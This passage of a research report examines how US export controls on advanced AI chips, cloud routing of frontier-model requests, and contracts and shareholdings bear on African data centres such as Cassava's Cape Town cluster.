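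| Egypt | D:3 and D:4 | Yes |
| South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and the rest of the continent | No D group | Not because of the destination |

Exporting advanced AI chips to Egypt requires a licence because Egypt is in country group D:4; a D:3 listing alone would not trigger the requirement. If the Egyptian AI factory uses A100s or newer data-centre GPUs, whoever shipped them probably needed BIS's permission.

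South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco have no such requirement, but some buyers there still need a licence. The rule applies to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it wants the chips. A Congolese bank would therefore need a licence to put its GPUs in Nairobi, and a Chinese cloud company needs one to bring advanced Nvidia chips into South Africa.

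Companies may not always have followed this part of the rules. BIS restated it on 31 May 2026 and insisted that it had applied since November 2023 (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). Reuters instead described an opening that the Commerce Department had created in 2025 when it stopped enforcing a broader rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote on social media that Chinese companies had very likely been buying chips abroad "at scale".

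### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Until November 2026, it was unclear whether US rules stopped a Chinese developer from renting Nvidia chips in a third country. BIS released a rule to deal with this on 16 November, according to its *News and Updates* page, and it took effect three days later.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives or will give companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power.

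To calculate a chip's TPP, multiply the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length of each operation in bits. If the chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 H100s or H200s in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a limit of about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips", which is also correct if it means B200s.

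| Chip | TPP per chip | Number of chips that reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 758 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |

Many African data centres have enough power for a cluster of 758 H200s, which needs only about 1.1 MW of IT load. The Cape Town cluster has 1,984 H200s and a TPP of about 31 million. Cassava would cross the limit if it rented about 38% of the cluster to companies covered by the rule.

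The rule directly affects one possible link between Africa and frontier AI. A leading Chinese laboratory would now need a licence to rent 1,000 H200s in Cape Town for experiments, while an American developer could rent the same chips without one, provided it used them for its own work.

### A Zimbabwean customer in Nairobi

Suppose a data centre in Nairobi has 2,000 H200s, and a mobile operator based in Harare, Zimbabwe, wants to rent some. Kenya is not in Group D, but Zimbabwe is in D:5. Whether the supplier or the data centre needs a licence depends on the arrangement.

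| Arrangement | TPP for companies from D:5 countries | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator rents 400 GPUs | 6.3 million | No |
| It rents 800 GPUs | 12.7 million | Yes |
| It rents 400 in Nairobi and 400 in Johannesburg | 12.7 million | Yes, if the two data centres are linked |
| It rents 400, and a bank in Kinshasa rents another 400 | 12.7 million | Probably |
| A Kenyan start-up rents 800 to train a model for the operator | 12.7 million | Yes, if the supplier knows |

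Data centres count as linked if they share resources and work as a single pool, even if the connection is only digital. It is less clear whether the computing power of two separate customers is counted together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds up all the computing power that covered companies receive, while Katten sometimes describes the limit as applying to a single company. An operator with several such customers would be wise to count their combined computing power.

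Moving the customer's office would not necessarily avoid the rule, which would still cover the operator's Kenyan subsidiary because its ultimate parent is in Harare. The rule would also cover a company based in Harare whose parent is in London.

If the chips are already in Nairobi when the Zimbabwean operator becomes a customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the data centre would need permission even though the chips have not moved. The rule applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, and BIS made no exception for American-owned data centres. A data centre that was already over the limit before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

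A much smaller site could fall under an older rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says that a licence is also required when a D:5 company is the main remote user of a data centre's chips, with more than half of the total computing power. That description includes no 12-million minimum. If a Nairobi site had 100 H200s and its supplier knew that the Harare operator would use 60 of them, the supplier might need a licence, although the TPP of those 60 would be under 1 million. For most African data centres this is a more realistic problem than the new limit, because few are known to have hundreds of advanced GPUs.

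An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest items in an online shop. It does not cover anything that generates text, images or software.

BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of this. WilmerHale notes that the agency used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules, since the provider does not ship anything to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's statements about existing data centres "contestable". But an African operator that depends on Nvidia for its next order would probably comply rather than challenge the rule in court.

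The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. BIS can add more countries later. Holland & Knight lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for approved companies. That could affect an African buyer whose distributor keeps its stock in Dubai, even if exports to the buyer's own country need no licence.

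### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader system that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with many exceptions. The rule divided countries into three tiers, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discussed at the time.

No African country was in the top tier, which contained the United States and 18 close allies. African countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could expect to be refused chips. All other African countries, including Egypt and South Africa, were in the middle tier. Each middle-tier country could receive chips with a total TPP of about 790 million through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, though companies and governments could qualify for more.

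The rule would not have been much of an obstacle to Africa's existing plans. Cassava's hoped-for 40,000 GPUs would be spread over several countries and years. The rule also let a buyer order more than twice the new 12-million limit without a licence, as WilmerHale notes, so a purchase the size of 750 H100s would not have needed one. It would have been a greater obstacle to the full 1 GW project at Olkaria in Kenya, which could have held over 500,000 chips.

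None of this applied in practice. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally removed it, although some lawyers had reported the May announcement as a rescission. Articles from early 2025 that describe a cap on chips for Kenya or Nigeria are therefore out of date.

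### Huawei's chips

An African operator could avoid Nvidia's supply problems by buying AI chips from Huawei, but this carries its own legal risk. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance saying it would presume that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had been made or sold in breach of US export rules. Anyone who then uses, sells, finances or services these chips without permission may also be breaking the rules. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) says this amounts to a prohibition for both American and non-American companies.

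Unlike the ordinary licence rules, this presumption depends on the chip, not the destination. A data centre in Kenya can import H200s without a US licence but could face US penalties for running Ascend 910Cs imported directly from China. It's hard to know how often BIS would pursue an African company for this. An operator that relies on American loans or software might still decide the risk is too great, or use the chips without disclosing it.

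This makes Huawei's chips harder to find from public sources. Chinese export data could show a rise in servers going to an African country, but the customs code would not show who made the processors inside. The number of Huawei chips in Africa is probably small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and demand in China is likely to absorb most of Huawei's output.

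### What licensing reveals to the public

BIS publishes its rules and country lists, so anyone can work out whether a shipment needed a licence. It does not normally publish licence applications or its decisions on them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps that information confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly describes detailed data on smuggling as difficult to collect under existing law.

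A licence for Egypt might therefore exist without any public sign of it. The most likely place to find one mentioned is a press release or financial filing from the buyer or seller. For South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco, there is usually no licence, even in the government's private files.

The November rule will give BIS, but not the public, much better records. American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries can receive chips without a licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report must identify the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An inventory of Africa's chips would need almost exactly this information, but none of the five countries is in Africa.

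Suppliers everywhere must also collect information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Nvidia's distributors may soon know a lot about who rents GPUs in Cape Town, although they have no duty to tell anyone but BIS.

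Governments in importing countries could also require more disclosure. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. If South Africa adopted the same requirement and published the disclosures, they would answer most of the questions that customs codes leave unanswered.

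## Where a model runs when it is called from an African cloud region

Most customers use a frontier model by sending requests to a cloud service and paying for the words going in and out, rather than by renting AI chips. The service may have an address in Cape Town while the chips that process the requests are on another continent.

The model lists published by Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not show any current frontier model running inference in Africa. Customers can call Anthropic's Claude models through Cape Town and OpenAI's GPT-5 models through Johannesburg, but both services may process the request anywhere in the world. As of June 2026, the only OpenAI chat model that Microsoft offered to run inside South Africa was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

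### The cloud regions open in Africa

| Company | Region | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Johannesburg ("South Africa North") | 2019 |
| Huawei | Johannesburg | 2019 |
| Amazon | Cape Town | 2020 |
| Oracle | Johannesburg | 2022 |
| Google | Johannesburg | 2024 |
| Huawei | Cairo | 2024 |

Microsoft also has a smaller region in Cape Town, mainly as a backup for Johannesburg. Its planned Kenyan region is still unbuilt.

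Four of the South African regions had AI chips for rent in the latest Oxford census.

A region's opening date says little about when its customers could use frontier models. Amazon's Cape Town region was over five years old when Bedrock, the company's service for calling AI models, arrived on 19 November 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available in additional Regions* (2025), Bedrock reached Calgary, Mexico and Bahrain the same day. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

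### Following one request from Cape Town

Suppose an insurer in Cape Town has a program that asks Claude to summarise a claim. Amazon's guide for South African customers, republished as HKU SPACE's *Scale AI in South Africa using Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference*, describes what happens next:

1. The program sends the text to Bedrock's address in Cape Town. The model name it uses begins with "global", which allows Bedrock to use other regions.
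2. Bedrock checks that the insurer has permission to use the model and the global routing.
3. Bedrock picks a region with available capacity and sends the text there, encrypted, over Amazon's own network.
4. Computers in that region run Claude.
5. The encrypted reply returns to the program through Cape Town.
6. Amazon's monitoring and audit services, CloudWatch and CloudTrail, log the request in Cape Town.

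Only step 4 matters for an inference link. The address, the bill and the logs' storage location would all show Cape Town even if Claude ran in Virginia.

Amazon calls this arrangement global cross-Region inference. It introduced the feature eleven weeks before Bedrock came to Cape Town, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). The feature is meant to handle more requests by using spare computing power wherever it is available.

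### What Amazon's model list establishes

AWS's *Regional availability by models* gives three ways to call a model and shows which of them work from each region. In November 2026, the Claude entries for Cape Town were as follows:

| Option | Where Amazon may process the request | Claude models available from Cape Town |
|---|---|---|
| In-Region | Only in the region the customer picks | None |
| Geographic | Within one area, such as the EU or India | None, because no area covers Africa |
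| Global | In any supported commercial region | 15, including Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |

"None" in the first row means only that Amazon sells no guarantee that Claude will run in Cape Town. It does not rule out Claude running there. Calgary also has no In-Region option for Fable 5.1, but AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's official information page, lists Calgary among the places that may process a geographic request sent from there. The same is true of Virginia, Ohio and Oregon.

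A global request from Frankfurt could, in principle, run in Cape Town, because AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* states that global requests can go to any of Amazon's commercial regions, including ones the customer has never switched on. At least one note on the page is outdated. It limits global routing to one Claude model and five regions, but the tables below it include Cape Town and several newer models.

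Amazon's regional listings give some evidence of where Claude runs. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Amazon's news blog listed only Northern Virginia and Stockholm as its Bedrock regions (Channy, 2026). On 1 July the Japanese firm Classmethod checked Amazon's model catalogue region by region and reported Fable 5 as active in Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo (*利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた*, 2026). None of these regions is in Africa, though it is unclear whether Classmethod checked Cape Town.

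Even a catalogue entry for Cape Town would not show that a model runs on chips there. According to Amazon's South African guide, global routing needs a definition of the model in the region where the request starts, so the entry could exist only to support routing.

Most Claude requests from Cape Town probably run abroad. Bedrock sends work to wherever Amazon has spare capacity, and Amazon is unlikely to have much in South Africa. This is an inference, and a few racks in Cape Town could still be handling some of the traffic.

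Customers may be able to find out more than outsiders, because CloudTrail's records of cross-region calls can include the region that processed the request. A customer using the Cape Town region could send a few thousand requests over several weeks and count how many each region processed. Even one processed in Cape Town would be good evidence of an inference link. If there were none, a link would be less likely, but Amazon could still use Cape Town at busier times or for other customers.

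### Microsoft's global, data-zone and regional deployments

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through a service called Foundry. A customer who sets up a model there picks a deployment type, which determines where the processing may happen. Microsoft's table of models, as it stood in June 2026, listed the following for South Africa North:

| Deployment type | Where Microsoft may process the request | OpenAI models available |
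|---|---|---|
| Global | Any Azure region where the model is deployed | Most of the GPT-5 family up to GPT-5.5, and older models |
| Data zone | Anywhere in the United States, or anywhere in the EU | None |
| Regional | Only the customer's chosen region | Two embedding models, and GPT-4o (May 2024 version) |

The embedding models turn text into lists of numbers, useful for searching documents, but they do not write answers. GPT-4o does, and it is the best documented case of an OpenAI chat model in Africa. It was available for regional processing only to customers who reserved capacity, and the table does not show whether any did. GPT-4o was a frontier model in 2024 but is not one now.

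South Africa North has a check mark for GPT-5.4 in the table's global rows, which means that a customer can set up a global deployment of the model there. Microsoft may then process each request in Johannesburg, if it hosts the model there, or in Sweden or Texas. As with Claude in Cape Town, the table establishes an access link but doesn't show where the model runs.

Microsoft's region in Dubai was further ahead. Its customers could reserve regional capacity for several newer models, including GPT-5.1.

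When Microsoft released OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, it offered them in global and data-zone deployments and added an Asia-Pacific zone, but did not announce an African one. OpenAI's GPT-6 models are newer than the June table, so applying this method to them requires a newer list.

### How to read the brackets in the Copilot table

Microsoft also offers models inside Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants. Microsoft's table of these models has a column for South Africa and, unlike the Foundry table, shows when a feature is available but uses an OpenAI service on Azure in another region. Those entries are in brackets.

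In March 2026 the South African column read:

| Model | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | (GA) | Generally available, processed in another region |
| GPT-5 chat and GPT-5 reasoning | (GA) | Generally available, processed in another region |
| GPT-5.2 | – | Not available |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Experimental | Available as an experiment, location not given |

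This is direct evidence that, at least in this product, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 have an access link without an inference link. GPT-5 appeared without brackets only for Europe and the United States.

The lack of brackets in Claude's entry does not show that Claude runs in South Africa, because the brackets apply only to OpenAI's models on Azure. Claude's entry was also the same in 17 of the table's 18 columns, including Norway's and South America's, and it would be surprising if Microsoft had installed an experimental model in all of those places.

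### Gemini and Google's Johannesburg region

Google has a cloud region in Johannesburg but does not promise to run Gemini there. Google Cloud publishes tables of the places where it commits to run each model. The table for Google's own models, which covers models up to Gemini 4 Argon, has columns for the United States, the EU and eleven individual countries, none of them African. The tables for Claude and for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have no African column either.

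A customer in Johannesburg can choose an address in one of the listed places, such as Belgium for Claude, and the processing then happens outside Africa. The customer can instead use Google's global address, but Google Cloud warns that users of this address cannot control or know which region handles a request. Google may use any of its locations, so the processing could happen in Johannesburg.

If Google adds a Johannesburg address for Gemini, that will not by itself show that the model runs there. Google Cloud notes that some regional addresses, such as those in the Middle East, do not guarantee that processing happens in a specific place. Google's table of processing locations would also need a Johannesburg column.

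Google Cloud's *Locations for machine learning services* lists Johannesburg as a region where customers can train and run custom models. A university could train a small language model there, or a company could run one it had downloaded, and neither would involve Gemini.

### Sorting the models by type of link

If the lists show that the cloud company offers to run the model only in the African region, there is a documented inference link once someone uses the offer. If the company states that the model runs in another region, there is only an access link. If it allows the model to run anywhere, the access link is documented, but the lists don't show whether there is also an inference link.

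| Model | How an African customer reaches it | Stated place of processing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Amazon, Cape Town | Any supported commercial region | Access link; inference link cannot be determined |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Microsoft, Johannesburg, global deployment | Any Azure region with the model | Access link; inference link cannot be determined |
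| GPT-5 | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Another region | Access link only |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Google, with a European address | Europe | Access link only |
| Gemini, at Google's global address | Google | Any Google Cloud location | Access link through the region's owner; inference link cannot be determined |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Microsoft, Johannesburg, reserved regional capacity | Johannesburg | Local processing on offer, but no longer a frontier model |

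Each result applies only to one model called in one way, so GPT-5 could have a different result in Foundry than in Copilot Studio. Each result also needs a date, because Amazon can add destinations to its global routing without changing the name customers use, and a model can gain or lose a region in a few weeks, as Fable 5 did between June and July. Amazon's November list had no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.1's result should not be assumed to apply to it.

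The undetermined rows should get the grade "no public evidence found" for an inference link. The lack of public evidence is fairly weak evidence that no link exists, since a company that routes requests worldwide has little reason to publish where each one was processed.

### Why a fast reply proves little

A user in Johannesburg might try to locate a model by timing it. A signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so the time until the first word arrives sets a maximum distance:

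maximum distance = (time to first word ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the first word arrived after 20 milliseconds, the chips would have to be within 2,000 kilometres of the user, and so almost certainly in southern Africa. If it arrived after 200 milliseconds, the limit would be 20,000 kilometres, half the Earth's circumference, so the chips could be anywhere. Frontier models usually take longer than 200 milliseconds to produce their first word, because they have to process the prompt and the request may have to wait for a free chip.

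A slow reply doesn't show that the chips are far away. Frankfurt is about 8,700 kilometres from Johannesburg, so the round trip adds at least 87 milliseconds to a request. A long prompt or a busy server can easily add more.

Timing the connection instead of the answer is even less useful. When a user connects to Google's global address, Google ends the encrypted connection as close to the user as possible, then passes the request on. The connection time would reflect the distance to Google's nearest entry point, which could be in Johannesburg even when Gemini is running in Iowa.

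An analyst might learn something about where the model runs by averaging response times over thousands of identical short requests, especially if they also timed the same model at an address with a known location. But the two sites could have different chips or different numbers of users, so even a clear gap between the averages would be hard to interpret.

### Why data-residency promises prove little

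Companies often promise that data will stay in a country or region, but the promise usually covers where data is stored, not where a model processes it.

Amazon keeps logs and stored settings in Cape Town but may send the prompt abroad. Microsoft promises to keep stored data within a broad geography, such as "Middle East & Africa", but processes global requests wherever the model is deployed. Google keeps stored files in the location the customer chooses, whichever address the customer uses to call the model. A bank could therefore truthfully say that its AI records stay in South Africa even if every answer was generated in Europe.

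A provider's promise to process requests in a particular region is much better evidence of where a model runs. Amazon makes this promise for its In-Region option and Microsoft for its regional deployments, but neither option was available for a current frontier model in South Africa.

Amazon recommends global routing only for work without data-residency needs, and advises South African customers to check whether it is compatible with POPIA, the country's data-protection law. Customers who decide it is not can set a rule that blocks global requests, but they would then be unable to call Claude from Bedrock's Cape Town address. This is perhaps the clearest practical sign of how much the region depends on computers elsewhere.

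### Cassava's model exchange

Cassava Technologies, which has about 2,000 H200s in Cape Town, launched the Cassava AI Multi-Model Exchange (CAIMEx) in November 2025. The service gives African mobile operators and developers access to models from companies including Anthropic and Google, according to TelecomTV's *Cassava gives its AI factories a local flavour*.

This is an access link, unusual because the seller, Cassava, owns a large local cluster. The exchange most likely forwards Claude requests to Anthropic or one of the big cloud companies rather than running them on that cluster. Anthropic does not release Claude's files for download, and there is no public sign that it has installed Claude on Cassava's chips.

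It is harder to tell where Google's models run. Google publishes the Gemma models for anyone to run, and Cassava could easily host those in Cape Town. Google also sells a version of Gemini for customers' own data centres, so Cassava could host Gemini locally too. A list of the exchange's models and where each one runs would resolve the question.

TelecomTV describes the AI factory as "hosting multiple AI models", which suggests that some run locally. The exchange includes Nvidia's packaged models and tools, which are good candidates for running there. Cassava's software for managing mobile networks also runs on the exchange, but the model it uses is undisclosed.

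Cassava wants "sovereign AI factories" that keep intelligence within African borders. That description reasonably fits renting GPUs in Cape Town to South Africa's research council, but it would not fit a Claude request that leaves the country.

### Chinese clouds and downloaded models

Chinese cloud companies could provide an inference link without any American company. Alibaba, for example, runs a cloud and develops its own Qwen models. A Chinese company runs one of the South African regions with AI chips for rent. As with Amazon or Microsoft, evidence of a link would be a model list in which the company promises processing in Johannesburg.

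The big American cloud services offer no easy way to run open-weight models in Africa. AWS lists ten regions where customers can call DeepSeek V3.2, including Jakarta and São Paulo but not Cape Town. Google promises to process its open-weight models only in the United States, the EU or Singapore.

An African company can still download a model and run it on rented or purchased chips. The main requirement is enough memory. DeepSeek V3.2 has about 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes:

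- Memory in one server with eight H200s: 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes
- Left over for users' conversations: 1,128 − 671 = 457 gigabytes

One of the roughly 248 servers in Cassava's cluster would therefore be enough. Most other African sites are not known to have any H200s, so for them the supply of chips is a bigger obstacle than the model.

Hosting DeepSeek R1 is an inference link to frontier AI only if the host runs the full model and that model still counts as frontier. DeepSeek also released much smaller models under the R1 name, and a company that advertises "DeepSeek R1" on a single graphics card is almost certainly running one of those. Open-weight models also tend to trail the best closed ones, and a model from early 2025 is well behind by now.

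Suppose a hospital in Nairobi runs a powerful Chinese model on its own server and passes both checks. This would be an inference link, but it would show very little about the model's developer. The developer may not know the hospital exists, normally receives no payment or patient data, and could not switch the model off. If the hospital adjusted its copy to understand Swahili medical notes, that would not create a training link, because the developer would have no part in the work.

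Some licences require large companies to pay or ask permission, and a host may buy technical support from the developer. Such a contract would be evidence of a business relationship, but the model's presence on the server would not. The same applies to American developers. For example, a start-up in Lagos can run one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models without becoming an OpenAI customer.

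## Reading cloud contracts, shareholdings and loans

A company can run a downloaded model without dealing with its developer, so evidence of a commercial tie has to come from contracts, accounts and financial filings. These records show that Google, Nvidia and a US government agency own shares in Cassava Technologies, which runs Africa's largest well-documented cluster of AI chips. They do not show a frontier developer renting computing capacity in Africa. Rwanda has a published agreement with Anthropic, but as both sides describe it, the agreement provides for the use of Claude models and not for computing capacity.

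### What each kind of document leaves out

| Document | What it can establish | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notice | What a public body bought, from whom and for how much | Where the service runs |
| Signed agreement | What each side has promised | Often the text itself, because the parties publish only a summary |
| Company accounts | Parent companies, debts and dealings within the group | Customers' names |
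| Stock-exchange filing | Exact shareholdings and large contracts | The customer's name, if the company keeps it confidential |
| Merger decision | That a buyer acquired a stake, and any conditions the regulator set | Small stakes that bring no control |
| Development bank's project page | Amount, purpose, countries, and dates of approval and payment | Tenants and chips |

Suppose a procurement notice showed that a Kenyan ministry had bought $2 million of Microsoft's Azure services from a reseller in Nairobi. That would be good evidence of a sale, but Microsoft could still process the ministry's requests in Johannesburg, Sweden or Texas.

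How much a company publishes depends largely on how it raises money. Cassava is not listed on a stock exchange. Much of the financial detail about it comes from a subsidiary, Liquid Intelligent Technologies, which runs the group's fibre network and cloud business and reports to its bondholders.

Liquid's reports may not cover the GPUs in Cape Town. Liquid Intelligent Technologies' *Annual Financial Statements* (2026) value its computer equipment at $2.7 million in February 2026, while the GPUs probably cost at least $45 million. Unless Liquid recorded them among its $45 million of unfinished projects, another Cassava company probably owns or leases them.

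The accounts also list Liquid's dealings with its sister companies. For example, Africa Data Centres owed Liquid about $117 million in February 2026. The list would not include an outside customer that rented chips or space from the group.

Development banks' pages are useful for checking whether money has been paid out. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, signed a loan to Liquid's South African business in December 2024 but did not pay it out until April 2026, 16 months later, according to its *Summary of Investment Information* (2025).

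### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

News reports may use "partnership" for an African customer buying cloud services, a cloud company renting space in an African building, an AI developer renting computing there, or a government signing a cooperation agreement with a developer. One project can combine several of these. At Olkaria in Kenya, G42 was to build a data centre that Microsoft would use, and the government was asked to guarantee payments. An official quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) said the guarantee would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers".

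African customers do buy cloud services. Liquid Intelligent Technologies' cloud and cybersecurity business had revenue of $102.6 million in the nine months to November 2025, up 21.7% on a year earlier, according to its *Financial Results for the Third Quarter and Nine Months Ended 30 November* (2026). Paid cloud licences rose 21.4%. Liquid was Microsoft's Partner of the Year in Egypt, so some of this revenue probably comes from reselling Microsoft's products, which does not require a server in Africa.

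Cassava and Mauritius Telecom signed a memorandum in November 2026 that may lead to a purchase of African computing but is not yet a firm order. They agreed to explore using the Cape Town cluster for Mauritius Telecom's AI services, as well as Cassava's exchange for models such as Claude, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Cassava and Mauritius Telecom Partner to Expand AI Services in Africa* (2026).

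Evidence of cloud companies renting space is less specific. Finnfund's *Cassava Technologies receives USD 90 million equity investment for expanding digital infrastructure* (2024) describes Cassava's customers as mostly businesses and hyperscalers, without naming any. Finnfund, a Finnish state development investor, was describing the whole group, so some of those hyperscalers might buy fibre capacity but rent no space. Teraco estimates that hyperscalers own or rent up to 60% of South Africa's capacity. This is better evidence that they rent space there, but it doesn't show which companies are in which buildings.

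This report has no documented example of a frontier developer renting computing in Africa, and none of the customers Cassava has named is a frontier developer. Elsewhere, such deals can be large enough to attract attention. Nscale, a London cloud company, has a $45 billion agreement to provide computing to Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *AI cloud firm Nscale seeks US$3.5 billion in pre-IPO financing*. A developer that rented a few hundred GPUs in Cape Town for experiments would have much less reason to announce it.

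Price is one reason to doubt that many developers would rent chips in Africa. Renting an H100 there cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, against a world average of $7.32, according to a price-tracking company quoted by allAfrica. At those rates, renting a thousand H100s in Africa would cost about $4.5 million a month more than the world average. A large customer could negotiate a discount, but it could do the same elsewhere.

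### Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic

Rwanda and Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum of understanding that builds on an education partnership from November 2025. Anthropic describes the memorandum as its first with a government in Africa to cover several sectors.

Under the agreement, government developers get Claude, the programming tool Claude Code, training, and credits for calling Anthropic's models from their own software. Anthropic will also support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal mortality. The education part includes 2,000 Claude Pro subscriptions for Rwandan educators and a Claude-based learning assistant in eight African countries.

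Neither side's announcement commits anyone to providing computing capacity in Africa. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, lists access to tools, training and technical support, much as Anthropic's announcement does. Anthropic does mention "investing in skills, infrastructure, and institutions", but gives no site, number of chips or budget for the infrastructure. The announcements only summarise the memorandum, so the full text could contain more, though both sides would probably have mentioned a promise to build a data centre.

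The agreement is good evidence that Rwanda uses a frontier model, but not that an African data centre has any of the four links, because Rwandan officials can use Claude without relying on a data centre in Africa. To show a link, the agreement would have to involve an African site, for example by requiring Claude to run in Kigali or by having a Rwandan data centre resell it.

The same test applies to a government's agreement with OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. Training courses and free subscriptions are commitments to use a model. A commitment to provide computing capacity would specify a location, an amount in chips or megawatts, a date and who has to pay.

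### Who owns Cassava

Liquid's accounts list a chain of four parent companies. Its immediate parent is Liquid Telecommunications (Jersey), which belongs to Cassava Technologies, also in Jersey. Cassava's parent is Econet New Arx, and the ultimate parent is Econet Global, both incorporated in Mauritius. Econet is the telecoms group of Cassava's founder, Strive Masiyiwa.

This ownership chain matters because the US licence rule for chips also covers buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in an embargoed country, such as Zimbabwe, where Masiyiwa built his first network. Mauritius is not embargoed, but a company can have its headquarters outside the country where it is incorporated.

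Cassava's outside investors include several development agencies as well as Google and Nvidia:

| Investor or lender | Amount on the public record | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $25 million in shares | Reducing Liquid's debt |
| Google | Part of a $90 million share purchase in 2024 | Expanding Cassava's network and data centres |
| DFC, the US development finance agency | Up to $50 million of the same $90 million | Up to four data centres outside South Africa |
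| DFC, earlier | Support for a $300 million debt facility | Africa Data Centres |
| STANLIB, a South African asset manager | $100 million | A minority stake in the South African data-centre business |
| IFC | Loan of up to 1,029 million rand (about $65 million) | Refinancing Liquid's South African network business |

Nvidia's investment in Cassava shows that an undisclosed figure can appear later in a different document. Launch Base Africa's *Nvidia Joins Google in Backing Cassava’s African Supercomputing Play* (2025) reported that the companies did not disclose the size of the investment in October 2025. Three months later, Liquid told bondholders that the investment was $25 million.

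TechAfrica News' *Cassava Technologies Secures $150M+ Equity Injection for Liquid Telecom Debt Refinancing* (2025) reported that Nvidia's investment, the STANLIB sale and new money from existing shareholders would all help to refinance Liquid's debt, so the money was not for chips. Even if it had been, $25 million would have bought only about 400 GPUs at Cassava's own estimate of $60,000 each.

Nvidia's percentage stake in Cassava is not public, and the dollar amount is not enough to calculate it. An investment of $25 million would have bought 5% if Cassava was worth $500 million afterwards, or 1.25% if it was worth $2 billion. For a listed company, filings can show the percentage. Nvidia owns 11.5% of the American cloud company CoreWeave, according to a filing cited in Jander (2026), *NVIDIA Tops CoreWeave Stake with $2 Billion*.

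Google's stake is even less clear, because Google, DFC and Finnfund announced the $90 million together without saying how much each invested. If DFC invested its full $50 million, Google and Finnfund put in $40 million between them. Google also supplies the group, since Liquid recently added capacity on Google's Equiano undersea cable.

DFC's *Public Information Summary* says the project would support up to four data centres in Kenya, Ghana, Morocco and Nigeria, with a combined capacity of up to 20 MW. The $50 million was not for the Cape Town cluster, although the earlier debt facility may have helped to pay for South African buildings. The summary does not mention AI chips or name any customers. It describes Cassava as an issuer, and Finnfund calls the deal an equity investment, but Early Warning System's *Cassava Technologies Limited*, an entry in a database of development projects, lists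 it as a loan, so it is safer to check the original documents than to rely on the database.

Reports also differ on what STANLIB bought. Some describe a stake in Africa Data Centres as a whole, but Econet's *Liquid Intelligent Technologies Announces Debt Repayment and Aggrees New Credit Facilities* says the stake was only in the South African business and that Cassava still owns all of the holding company. TechCentral reported that South Africa's Competition Commission approved the purchase without conditions in January 2026. The approval confirms a change in who owns part of the business, but does not show who uses the computers.

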